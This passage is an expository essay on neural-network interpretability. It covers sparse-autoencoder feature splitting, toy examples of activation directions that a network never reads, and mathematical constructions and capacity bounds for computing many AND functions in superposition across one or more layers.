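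The same arithmetic accounts for feature splitting, in which one latent in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. In the standard example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into latents for base64 letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Dorrell showed that in the best dictionary no latent is active only when another one is, so the best larger dictionary doesn't keep the general latent alongside the narrower ones. Whenever a narrow latent is active, the general one would be too, and a single latent that points along their sum has a smaller sparsity penalty than the pair, just as √2 is less than 2. With enough latents, splitting continues until every separate direction in the data has its own latent. Feature splitting is therefore weak evidence about whether the network itself represents the general concept.

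In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a final list of features. They used autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, and inserted latents from larger ones into smaller ones to see whether the reconstruction improved. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding latents like these tended to improve the reconstruction, which means the smallest dictionary was missing features.

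The larger dictionaries had the opposite problem, because many of their latents were combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the first. The second one split each of the 49,152 latents into about four parts from a shared set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts including science, famous people and German. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The breakdown is incomplete, because the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. It also doesn't show whether GPT-2 computes with "Einstein" or with the parts. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

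### One direction in ten

The last Apollo example concerns directions that the rest of the network never reads. A layer has one input x and ten neurons, and it approximates x². One way to do this is to let the neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), and so on up to ReLU(x − 9), and to output

ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2·ReLU(x − 9)

This is exactly x² for every whole number from 0 to 10. At x = 3, for example, it is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

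The rest of the network receives only this sum, which is the dot product of the activation with the vector (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Changes in the nine dimensions at right angles to that vector don't affect the output. For example, adding 2 to the first neuron and subtracting 1 from the second changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0. But the activations vary in all ten dimensions, because each neuron switches on at a different value of x. An autoencoder trained on them would probably learn latents for ranges of x, and no latent for x².

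A reader who tried the example recovered the right direction by analyzing the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. This gradient is always the readout vector. The result supports the Apollo researchers' argument, because the gradient depends on the weights after the layer and can't be calculated from the activations alone.

If a layer computed only one function, anyone could also find the direction by reading the output weights. The researchers therefore describe a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons, and writes the results into a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron serves 20 functions on average, which can work if few of the functions are active on any one input. Each function has a ten-dimensional subspace in which only one direction matters, and all these subspaces overlap. An autoencoder would divide them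 into latents that seem to make sense, because latents from the same subspace activate on related inputs, but the latents would have complicated connections to the next layer. The researchers did not estimate how much of a real language model's activations lies in the directions that don't matter. Based on the results with autoencoders so far, one reader tentatively doubted that it is enough to swamp the useful latents.

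### Can experiments on the network settle it?

Several readers accepted the examples but thought the post's title was too strong. One suggested testing each latent by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. Such interventions support many of the best-known features, including the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They can also reveal directions that don't affect the output, such as the nine irrelevant ones in the x² example.

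But a latent can pass this test without being a feature of the model. Increasing the "blue square" latent strengthens both blue and square in the later layers, as its label predicts, even if the network has no variable for blue squares. Another participant in the discussion similarly objected that an intervention can't distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction close to it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that an intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. When researchers remove an attention head, for instance, later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss.

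Korznikov and colleagues checked how demanding such tests are. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they trained autoencoders while holding some parts at or near random values. In one version the latents' directions stayed fixed at their random starting points, and in another they could turn by at most 37 degrees. On a test of precise edits to the model's behavior, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. On descriptions, the scores were 0.87 and 0.90. These results count more against the tests than against the autoencoders. The restricted autoencoders were not entirely random, because their remaining parts were still trained.

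Steering can also be unreliable. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced Anthropic's basic steering results on Llama 3.1 with publicly available autoencoders, but found that success depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

Another objection was that the mismatch may not matter. One reader argued that a network doesn't compute with human concepts, so researchers are always translating. For example, if a dictionary contains "red square" and "red circle", researchers can add up their effects to get the effect of "red". The reader thought that knowing which concepts a network represents is already valuable and that it is useful to study a computation at several levels of detail, and saw no need for the latents to match the network's own features.

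The Apollo researchers answered that the neurons would pass the same tests. A list of every neuron's value describes the activation perfectly, without an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and every feature of the model is some combination of neurons. Someone could in principle use the rest of the network to work out which combinations matter. But a decomposition is supposed to identify those combinations, and if that requires information about later computations, then activations alone were not enough. The reader replied that people can learn far more about a network's concepts from "red square" than from a list of neuron values.

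I think the reader is right about some uses and the Apollo researchers about others.

Latents for "red square" and "red circle" are enough to show whether a network represents color. But if the network is given a red triangle, which was missing from the autoencoder's training data, its own "red" variable still works, while the dictionary has no latent for the new object. Predictions based on the dictionary can therefore fail on the unfamiliar inputs that matter most for safety.

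Another reader gave a different defense of activations, arguing that someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, and that this information comes from the data. The Apollo researchers agreed that their examples were not conclusive, and said this was why the title had "may be" in it.

### What transcoders and end-to-end training fix

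Some methods use more of the network than one layer's activations. A transcoder only has to match an MLP's output, so its training doesn't reward describing directions that the output weights discard. In the x² example, it would ignore the nine irrelevant dimensions. It might still need several latents to approximate the curve, each covering part of the range, but they would all write to the same output direction, making their shared role easier to see. The Apollo researchers expected ordinary transcoders to struggle with this step, though they thought some kind of transcoder could probably manage it.

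Transcoders don't solve the problem of the curve that the network ignores or the problem of color and shape. A reader gave the example of an MLP that only rotates a plane in which the data happen to lie on a curve. A transcoder could predict the rotated points with one latent for each segment of the curve, although the MLP applies the same rotation to the whole plane. Similarly, if an MLP passes on color and shape separately, a transcoder can still use one latent for each colored shape, because that is sparser. The Apollo researchers agreed with both points.

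End-to-end training, as in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), puts the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the network and trains the autoencoder to keep the network's final output the same. The autoencoder then needs no latents for variation that doesn't affect the output, such as the nine irrelevant directions. This should also help with the 500 segments, because the loss now penalizes errors more where the output is sensitive to them.

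But end-to-end training still rewards sparsity on a particular dataset. For the network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) on a circle, one latent per arc gives nearly the right output on every data point, so training doesn't favor latents for x and y. Training also keeps the "blue square" latent for the same reason. The first dictionary would fail on points off the circle, and the second would fail on new combinations of color and shape, but the training data contains neither.

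Another proposal is to penalize the number of connections between latents in different layers. This penalty is closer to the definition of the model's features. Participants in the discussion who had used related penalties called them brittle and painful to train. By then, the Apollo researchers were also trying to split the weights into circuits directly, without first looking for features in the activations.

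## How can one layer compute more functions than it has neurons?

Any method that splits a network's weights into circuits must handle neurons that belong to many circuits at once. Hänni and colleagues used a task they call the universal AND to show how extensively circuits can share neurons. A layer receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, and only a few are active (equal to 1) at any time. The layer must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise.

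ANDs are a useful test case because many features combine simpler ones. *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the online post that the paper grew out of, gives the example of a vision network that detects a car by combining "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top". Other logical functions can be written as weighted sums of the inputs and their ANDs. For example, "exactly one of x and y" equals x + y − 2(x AND y).

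If a layer has a separate neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), for each of the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 inputs, nearly all of its neurons output zero at any moment. When three inputs are active, for example, only three pairs have both inputs active, so only three neurons have a nonzero output.

### Sharing neurons among pairs

The shared version connects each input to each neuron with probability p, using a weight of 1 if they are connected and 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so its output is the number of active inputs connected to it minus 1, or 0 if there are none. A neuron therefore responds whenever any two of its connected inputs are active. To read off the AND of x and y, we average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

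With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each neuron reads about 100 inputs, and any given pair of inputs shares about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 neurons. If x and y are the only active inputs, all their shared neurons output 1, so their average output is exactly 1. If a third input, z, is also active, the roughly 10 shared neurons that read z output 2 and the other 90 still output 1, so the average is about 1.1. If x and z are active but y is not, the 10 neurons that read z output 1 and the other 90 output 0, so the average is about 0.1.

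In this way 10,000 neurons compute 499,500 ANDs, about 50 per neuron, with a typical error of 0.1. Some errors are larger by chance. Usually 4 to 16 of the shared neurons also read z, but there are half a billion combinations of a pair and a third input, and the worst would give an error of roughly 0.33.

The error grows as more inputs become active:

| Number of active inputs | Readout if x and y are both active | If only one of them is | If neither is |
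|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.41 |

With 11 active inputs, the readout for a false AND is 1.0, the same as for a true AND with only two active inputs, so no fixed threshold separates true from false. The construction depends on sparsity, and Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

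One objection is that the layer may be unnecessary. We can approximate the AND of x and y directly from the inputs as (x + y)/2 − ¼, which gives −¼, ¼ or ¾ when zero, one or two of them are active. The error is always ¼, however many other inputs are active. In the worked example, the plain average is more accurate than this only while at most three inputs are active. With four active, it gives 0.3 for a pair with one active member, where the correct value is 0.

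But widening the layer can reduce its error, while the error of the direct readout can't shrink. The direct readout also fails for "exactly one of x and y". A sum of separate contributions from x and y can't be high when only one input is on and low when both or neither are on, and its error on this function is at least ½. With the layer, we can compute the function by subtracting twice the AND from x + y, which only doubles the error of the AND.

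### How wide the layer has to be

A smaller p reduces the interference but leaves each pair fewer shared neurons. With 10,000 neurons and p = 0.03, a pair shares 9 neurons on average, and about 60 of the 499,500 pairs share none, so the layer can't compute their ANDs.

More neurons allow a smaller p. With a million neurons and p = 0.01, each pair again shares about 100 neurons, and a third active input adds an error of only about 0.01. For 1,000 inputs, using one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons. But the same million neurons would work almost as well for a million inputs, which have about 500 billion pairs. This is because the number of neurons that a pair shares depends on the width and on p, not on the number of inputs. Extra inputs only make it more likely that some combination has an unusually large error, and a slightly wider layer makes up for this.

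Hänni and colleagues turned this into a theorem. If the number of active inputs has a fixed limit and every readout must be within ε of the right answer, the width needed grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². The theorem describes how the width grows, but not how large it is for networks of ordinary size. The proof uses a width of log⁸ m/ε², and for 1,000 inputs log⁸ m alone is over 5 million, ten times as many neurons as using one per pair. A reader of the post pointed out that for 100 inputs and 100 neurons its formula for p gives 2.12, which can't be a probability. The worked example shows that the proof's safety margins are generous, but also that the method needs thousands of neurons to be accurate.

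The same idea works for ANDs of three or more inputs. For three, the bias is −2, so a neuron responds only when at least three of its inputs are active. With 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, a set of three inputs shares only about 10 neurons, compared with about 100 for a pair. To get back to 100, p must rise to about 0.22, which increases the interference. Since any logical function of a few inputs is a sum of ANDs, a single layer can in principle compute all such functions at once. But the number of ANDs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and their errors add up.

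One layer can compute more functions than it has neurons partly because the readouts, rather than the layer's weights, specify which ANDs matter. Each of the 499,500 pairs has its own set of about 100 neurons to average, and listing all these sets would take about 50 million entries. No real network would contain all these readouts, and the post doesn't claim that one would. It assumes that later parts of the network read the few ANDs they need.

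This is also why the result doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's lower bound, which applies to layers that must compute a particular list of ANDs with both inputs and outputs in superposition.

### What it means to represent a feature

If every AND is available in the layer's activation, whether each one counts as a feature of the network depends on how accurate a readout must be. Hänni and colleagues compare two standards of accuracy.

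Let a(x) be the activation on input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The feature is **linearly separable** if some readout vector r gives a higher value of r · a(x) for every input with the feature than for any input without it. This is the usual standard, and a linear probe with perfect accuracy shows that a feature meets it. The feature is **ε-linearly represented** if, for some r, r · a(x), plus a constant if necessary, is within ε of f(x) on every input. The readout must then be close to 0 or 1, not just on the correct side of a threshold.

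A linearly separable feature can still be hard for a later layer to use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, and the two features are "the first number is positive" and "the second number is positive". Both are linearly separable. But changing the first number from −0.001 to 0.001 barely changes the activation, even though the first feature goes from absent to present. To turn this difference of 0.002 into outputs near 0 and near 1, a later layer needs weights that magnify it about 500 times. Since the numbers can be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite weights are enough for every input.

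Hänni and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this example, that no single layer can make the AND of the two features even linearly separable. That is wrong. Three neurons can compute the smaller of the two numbers as

min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

which is positive exactly when both numbers are positive. However, the result can be as small as 0.001, and interference of 0.1 from other features would swamp it. So a network can combine features that are only separable, but it can't do so reliably while sharing neurons.

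With ε-linear representations, one neuron is enough to compute the AND of two features. It adds the two readouts, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU. If each readout is within ε of its true value, the AND is within 2ε. An error of 0.1 can become 0.2 after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.8 after three, so a deep network also needs a way to remove errors between steps.

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues use another standard, in which a ReLU cleans up each readout. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, this recovers a single active feature exactly. But it takes one ReLU per feature, and a hidden layer with fewer neurons than features has too few. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make a related distinction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* An activation can be a sum of feature directions even if no linear readout recovers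 the features from it. On this theory, a direction in activation space is useful for further computation only if something downstream can read its value with a small error.

Requiring a small error on every input is strict, but an average error can hide failure. When three of 1,000 inputs are active, a layer that always outputs 0 gets 99.9994 percent of the pairwise ANDs right. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much the choice of standard matters. They stored features as random directions and read each AND directly from the stored activation. Because they used a separate threshold unit for each pair, their results concern what can be read from an activation, not how neurons can be shared.

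One simulation computed ANDs of pairs of features, with 1,024 of about 1.1 trillion features active in about 273,000 dimensions. At least one output was wrong on 85 percent of inputs, and the expected number of wrong outputs per input was 427. But fewer than one output in 10²¹ was wrong, because nearly all the pairs were inactive and their ANDs were easy to get right. With k of m features active, getting every AND right on a typical input takes on the order of k log m dimensions, while getting them all right on every possible input takes on the order of k² log m. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, found the same difference for reading the features themselves.

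### When the inputs are already in superposition

So far each input has had its own dimension. In a real network, a middle layer receives features that earlier layers have packed into overlapping directions. The layer can still use the same construction if each neuron's weights are the sum of the directions of the features it connects to. The neuron then reads each of those features by an inner product.

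Inactive features no longer read exactly 0. Suppose 30,000 features share 10,000 dimensions, as random directions of length 1. Any two of them typically overlap by about 0.01, positive or negative. With three features active, each inactive feature typically reads about 0.017 in size, and a neuron with p = 0.1 adds up about 3,000 such readings. Their random signs make them partly cancel, leaving a total of typically about √3,000 × 0.017 ≈ 0.95 in size. This total sometimes exceeds the 1 needed to overcome the bias of −1, so about one in seven of the neurons that read no active feature will respond anyway.

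To avoid this, each neuron must read far fewer features (pm) than there are dimensions (d). But p can't be much smaller than 1/√d, or pairs of features stop sharing neurons. These conditions limit m to about d^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so m features need about m^(2/3) neurons. That gives 10,000 neurons for a million features, although the logarithmic factors matter a great deal at that size.

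Hänni and colleagues give a width of m^(2/3) for this case in their abstract, which agrees with this calculation, but √m in their Theorem 2, which would be only 1,000 neurons for a million features. Their proofs don't establish √m for this construction. In the sketch for Theorem 2, they claim that tracking the errors carefully gives √m, but it gives m^(2/3). In the appendix, they try to derive √m from another theorem, about computing a chosen list of ANDs, but the proof of that theorem supports only about m chosen ANDs with m^(2/3) neurons. All pairs among n inputs make about n²/2 ANDs, so this route needs about n^(4/3) neurons, more than the number of inputs. Adler and Shavit also credit the paper with the exponent ⅔.

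Computing only a chosen list of ANDs is more realistic, because the next layer can't handle an ever-growing number of features. The layer assigns each AND on the list its own random set of neurons and connects the AND's two inputs to that set. Each neuron then reads only the inputs of the ANDs assigned to it, which reduces interference. In the post, each set is very small and the layer can compute up to about d² ANDs, or roughly one per weight. In the paper, each set has about √d neurons, which lowers the error to about 1/√d but limits the layer to about d^(3/2) ANDs.

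### Random weights also compute ANDs

Both versions so far use specially designed weights, but Hänni and colleagues also proved that random weights work. If a layer's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and its biases are 0, a suitable readout can recover every pairwise AND from its activation.

We can read the AND of x and y by adding the outputs of neurons whose weights on x and y have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If x is active and y is not, a neuron's output doesn't depend on its weight for y. That weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so the two groups have the same average output and cancel. If both are active, the weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the difference is positive.

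For example, suppose the weights come from a standard normal distribution and only two inputs are active. If those inputs are x and y, neurons whose weights on x and y have the same sign output 0.80 on average, and neurons whose weights have opposite signs output 0.33. If the active inputs are x and some other input, both groups average about 0.56. The difference between the two averages therefore indicates whether x AND y is true. With 10,000 neurons, and the difference scaled so that it is 1 when the AND is true, the typical error is about 0.04.

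This method also works for inputs in superposition, and with far fewer neurons. The number of features can be any polynomial in the width d, such as d² or d³, with an error of about 1/√d. So √m neurons are enough, but the proof assumes that the number of active features is always the same, because the difference between the groups shrinks as more features become active. A readout scaled for two active inputs would output only a little over a third for a true AND when ten are active. To handle varying numbers of active features, Hänni and colleagues add layers that first bring all activations to the same length.

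In a comment on *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the researchers described an early experiment in which they trained a network with 100 inputs and 100 neurons to compute ANDs of its inputs. They then reset the first layer to random values, froze it, and trained only the readouts, and the errors were about as small as before. They called the evidence weak because they didn't yet know how small an error should count as success.

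Because a layer can compute nearly all combinations of its input features, a probe may find a combination that the network never uses. For example, a probe might find "French legal text" in a layer that receives "French" and "legal text" as separate features, even if no later layer uses the combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Sam Marks's observation that probes on language models can detect "exactly one of these two" for arbitrary pairs of features. They conclude that finding a concept with a probe may not be strong evidence that the model uses it, and that the same caution applies to features from sparse autoencoders.

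### Feature channel coding

In a random layer, two inputs share neurons by chance, so the weights show nothing about which ANDs the network uses. The weights can indicate which ANDs it uses if the layer assigns neurons to particular ANDs, an arrangement that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) call feature channel coding in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. Their work builds on an earlier construction by Adler and Shavit for computing chosen lists of ANDs.

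Each output feature has a code, which is a set of neurons. In one example, the code for x₃ AND x₆ consists of neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs have a weight of 1 on those two neurons and 0 on all the others, so the columns for x₃ and x₆ in the weight matrix are identical. With a bias of −1, each of the two neurons computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), the complete AND, by itself. The code brings the inputs that an output feature depends on together on the same neurons. If an input contributes to several output features, the layer connects it to all of their codes.

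In a layer with more output features than neurons, codes have to overlap. In the same example, the codes for x₂ AND x₄ and x₇ AND x₉ share neuron 2, so when x₇ and x₉ are active, neuron 2 responds and affects the readout for x₂ AND x₄. With codes of two neurons each, an average over the code would read ½ when it should read 0. With codes of 20 neurons that share only one, it would read 0.05. Longer codes therefore reduce the error from each accidental overlap, but they also overlap more often, so codes can't grow indefinitely.

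The method works best when each input contributes to only a few output features. If an input feeds 500 ANDs, each with a 20-neuron code, it has to connect to most of a 10,000-neuron layer, so it causes interference almost everywhere. Adler and Shavit use the method only for inputs that feed at most about the fourth root of the number of outputs, or about 32 for a million outputs, and handle the other inputs with different techniques.

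A code contains more information about the computation than a list of directions does. Two codes with little overlap give nearly perpendicular activation vectors, as in the usual picture of superposition. But the weights into a code also show which inputs the network combines, and the bias shows how many of them must be active. Adler and colleagues therefore describe a feature by its set of neurons and the logic they carry out, rather than by its direction alone.

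Hänni and colleagues, and Adler and Shavit, proved that these constructions are possible, but they did not prove that training produces them. Adler and colleagues report codes of this kind in small trained networks. Newgas (2025), however, trained networks on the universal AND task in *Compressed Computation* and found a different solution, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

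## How much computation fits into a network of many layers?

Each layer of a deep network has to store its results so that later layers can compute with them. Doubling a layer's width roughly squares the number of features it can store. But for the tasks Adler and Shavit studied, their lower bound on the number of neurons means doubling the width only about quadruples the number of features a layer can compute.

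### Counting the weights

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the same architecture must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, each of two out of m inputs. Then only the weights can determine which list the network computes. Two different lists give different outputs on some input, so they need different weights. If there are N possible lists, the weights need at least N different settings, and describing the weights takes at least log₂ N bits for almost every list.

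With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so an ordered list of 1,000 ANDs takes about 18,900 bits. That is about 2,400 weights of 8 bits each, or one 49 × 49 matrix. A million ANDs of a million inputs take about 39 million bits, or one 2,200 × 2,200 matrix of 8-bit weights. In general, m′ ANDs need on the order of m′ log m′ bits of weights. A layer of n neurons has n² weights, so if the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′).

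A bound of the same order holds even if the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs. Adler and Shavit consider only lists that differ from one another on more than 2ε of the inputs. Each of these lists needs its own weights, because two lists that each match the same network on all but ε of the inputs can differ from each other on at most 2ε. There are enough such lists to give the bound.

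The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds for any activation function and even for programs that aren't neural networks. It also limits how far anyone can shrink such a network by pruning it or by storing its weights less precisely. But it covers only almost all lists, and a list with a simple pattern can take far fewer bits. The universal AND, for example, computes every pair, so there is no choice of pairs to record. If the outputs may come in any order and the network may make mistakes, the proven minimum falls to the order of m′ bits.

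### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any list of ANDs without error in a fixed number of layers, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. This is within a factor of √(log m′) of the lower bound.

In the simplest task, which involves no logic, a layer of n neurons stores m on-or-off features and must pass them on in a different order. Each feature has a code, a random set of about log m neurons, and the average over those neurons gives the feature's value. The weights read every feature from its old code and write it to its new one. Because codes overlap, each reading picks up a little of the other features, and each neuron adds up the readings of about m log m/n features. The resulting noise on every neuron is on the order of m log² m/n². To keep it below ¼, n must be on the order of √m log m.

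A step function made of two ReLUs can then remove the noise:

s(x) = ReLU(2x − ½) − ReLU(2x − 1½)

This is 0 for any x up to ¼ and 1 for any x from ¾ upward, so 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 1. Because the output is exact, the next layer starts without errors and the network can repeat the process at any depth. The ANDs work in a similar way, with extra layers to control the noise.

The basic construction allows only two active inputs at a time. Extending it to v active inputs multiplies the width by a factor on the order of v · 2^v · log m, which for v = 10 is more than 10,000 even without the logarithm. Some limit on the number of active inputs is probably unavoidable. If a single layer could compute ANDs without such a limit, using slightly fewer neurons than outputs, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. The conjecture says roughly that no method of finding two perpendicular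 vectors in a long list is much faster than checking all pairs.

### Why depth makes errors worse

Researchers have separately studied how many whole circuits fit into a deep network. Suppose there are T small circuits, each an MLP with L layers of d neurons, and we want one MLP with L layers of D neurons to compute them all. D is smaller than Td, so the circuits can't each have their own neurons. But at most z circuits are active on any input, and an inactive circuit's neurons are all zero.

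In the construction, each circuit neuron has copies on S neurons of the large network, placed so that two circuits never share more than one neuron per set of copies. The large weight matrix is a sum with one term per circuit:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_Tw_TU_T

Uₜ reads circuit t's activations by averaging over the copies, wₜ is the circuit's own weight matrix, and Eₜ writes the result to the copies in the next layer. For example, with D = 1,000, d = 4, S = 6 and T = 557, each large neuron serves about 13 circuits.

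Overlap error is the part of an active circuit's signal that other circuits pick up because they share neurons with it. In the example, about 13 percent of the other circuits share a neuron with any given active circuit, and each of these picks up one-sixth of the active circuit's output. On average, the squared error is d/D times the squared signal, so z active circuits cause a typical error of √(zd/D) in each of the others, or about 0.06 for one active circuit.

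Propagation error appears one layer later and soon becomes the largest. An inactive circuit's activations should be zero, but its weights are still part of W. If it has picked up a small false signal, W multiplies this signal by the circuit's weights and writes the result to its neurons, some of which also belong to active circuits. An active circuit can therefore receive noise from any of the T circuits. Each one carries a mean squared error of about zd/D, and a fraction d/D of it reaches the active circuit, which gives a total of

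T × (zd/D) × (d/D) = zTd²/D²

Overlap error depends on how many circuits are active, but propagation error also grows with the number of circuits stored in the network.

The construction keeps this noise from spreading by requiring inactive circuits to ignore small inputs, so a large neuron that no active circuit uses stays at zero and passes nothing on. With one circuit active, at most 24 of the 1,000 neurons let noise through. Each layer then adds roughly the same amount to the squared error on the active circuits. Without this requirement, the noise would grow by a factor of √(Td/D), about 1.5, at every layer, or more than sevenfold over five layers. The researchers first proposed the approach in 2024 but miscalculated the errors for networks of several layers, which grow too fast in that version. They published the corrected construction described here in 2025.

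Interference can also wrongly switch a ReLU on or off. If a neuron should receive −0.1 and interference adds 0.3, it outputs 0.2 instead of 0. If it should receive 0.1 and interference subtracts 0.3, it outputs 0 instead of 0.1. In both cases the error is smaller than the interference, so the estimates above already cover it.

The average circuit works as long as zTd²/D² is small. For every circuit to work on every input, the unluckiest case must work too. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln N) times the typical size, and the number of possible sets of active circuits is on the order of T^z. This multiplies the squared error by about z log T. Ignoring the logarithm, the number of circuits that fit is about

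T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

The circuits have Td² weights per layer and the network has D², so for z = 1 this means that the circuits' weights must fit into the network's. The counting argument gave much the same limit for ANDs.

A network with only one layer of computation has no propagation error, because the input can be arranged so that the first step is exact. This may help to explain why the single-layer networks Newgas trained could spread every output over all their neurons. In a deep network, a neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through, so the researchers tentatively expect each circuit to use only a small fraction of the neurons. They don't expect most neurons to be silent, because a pair of ReLUs can suppress noise while both are on, as the step function s does for inputs above ¾.

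### Layers that only correct errors

A network can also use some of its layers only to remove errors. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct. A correcting layer takes random combinations of the on-or-off features, with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. Without noise these combinations would be whole numbers, so rounding them gives a cleaner copy of the features. The correcting layers double the network's depth, but a network of width D can then compute a sparse circuit of width about D^1.5, of any depth up to a polynomial in its width, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is a sketch and its supporting material is a draft.

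Adler and Shavit's limit of nearly D² is higher. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trace the difference to how each construction reads its features. When a layer stores F features in D dimensions, the typical interference in a linear readout, relative to the signal, is at least

√((F − D)/(D(F − 1)))

The smallest interference that any choice of directions and linear readouts can achieve is ½ for three features in a plane, which is the overlap in the triangle of the earlier example. For many features in D dimensions, it is about 1/√D, or 0.01 for a million features in 10,000 dimensions. A threshold works as long as the interference is small enough to leave the value on the correct side.

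This affects capacity through the length of the codes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a neuron in either construction can take part in about D codes before noise drowns out the signal, so a layer of D neurons can fill about D² places in codes. Hänni and colleagues give each AND a set of about √D neurons, which leaves room for about D²/√D = D^1.5 ANDs, the limit given earlier. Adler and Shavit need only a rough reading, because the next step rounds it to 0 or 1. Codes of about log m neurons are therefore enough, and the number of ANDs comes close to D².

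Shi and colleagues caution against ranking the two results by how strict their readouts are, because the results cover different tasks and rest on different assumptions. One important difference is how the required width grows with the number of active features, k. To compute a circuit of width n, Hänni and colleagues use a width on the order of n^(2/3)k², while the width in Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with k. Ignoring logarithms and constants, for a million features Adler and Shavit's network is narrower with up to five active features and wider with six or more. With ten active, even the formula of Hänni and colleagues gives a million neurons, so there is no superposition. These widths come from the constructions in the proofs, and better constructions may exist.

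### Typical inputs and worst-case inputs

As with the pairwise ANDs earlier, a layer needs more dimensions to work on every possible input than on typical ones. Suppose k features are active and each interferes with the feature we want to read by about 1/√D. On a typical input, some of these overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel and sum to about √(k/D). On the worst input, they all have the same sign and sum to k/√D. The typical sum stays below ½ until k is about D/4, but the worst-case sum reaches ½ when k is only about √D/2.

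Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for reading stored on-or-off features through a ReLU. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, the bounds allow about 700 active features in the typical case. In the worst case, they allow about 100 if the overlaps between directions all have the same size, and about 27 if the directions are random.

Li and colleagues show that even on random inputs, there are two standards of reliability for a layer's computation. One is that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero, and the other is that every output is right on nearly all inputs. The two can differ when a layer computes many ANDs from the same stored features, because misreading one feature can make many outputs wrong. If an inactive feature looks active, its AND with every active feature is wrong. A few inputs with many errors each can therefore keep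 the expected number of errors high even though most inputs have none.

Keeping the expected number of errors low therefore takes more dimensions than getting every output right on nearly all inputs. With 10 of a million features active, the formulas give about 2,600 dimensions for the first goal and 2,200 for the second. Both figures are for a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the sum of the two readings when one feature is active (1) and the sum when both are (2). But pairs with one active feature outnumber pairs with two by more than 200,000 to 1, so a threshold closer to 2 works better. The best threshold reduces the requirements to about 1,500 and 1,400 dimensions. Rare failures matter more in deep networks. If each of 50 layers were right on 99 percent of inputs, and their failures were independent, all 50 would be right on only about 60 percent.

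Borobia and colleagues tested worst-case readability on 40 published dictionaries of directions taken from real models, most of them produced by sparse autoencoders. For each dictionary, they calculated a number of active features at which every linear probe for some feature must fail on at least one input. This number was between 13 and 45, and it was 4 to 40 higher for random directions of the same shape. The dictionaries also had more interference than random directions, with a mean square 0.6 to 20 percent above the theoretical minimum. Nearly all of this excess disappeared in autoencoders trained on a copy of one of the models with random weights, so it seems to come from what the model learned. However, the counts of active features describe the worst possible input, and the dictionaries are only estimates of the models' features.

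### A test with 557 circuits

Researchers tested the circuit construction by setting a network's weights by hand. As in the example above, the network had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of four neurons each. Each circuit had to rotate a point in a plane by its own randomly chosen angle, five times in a row. The network had six layers, counting the input.

Plain rotations didn't meet the requirements, because a rotation passes small inputs on instead of ignoring them. The researchers therefore gave each circuit a switch α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it isn't. If a rotated coordinate should be r, the circuit computes

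ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α

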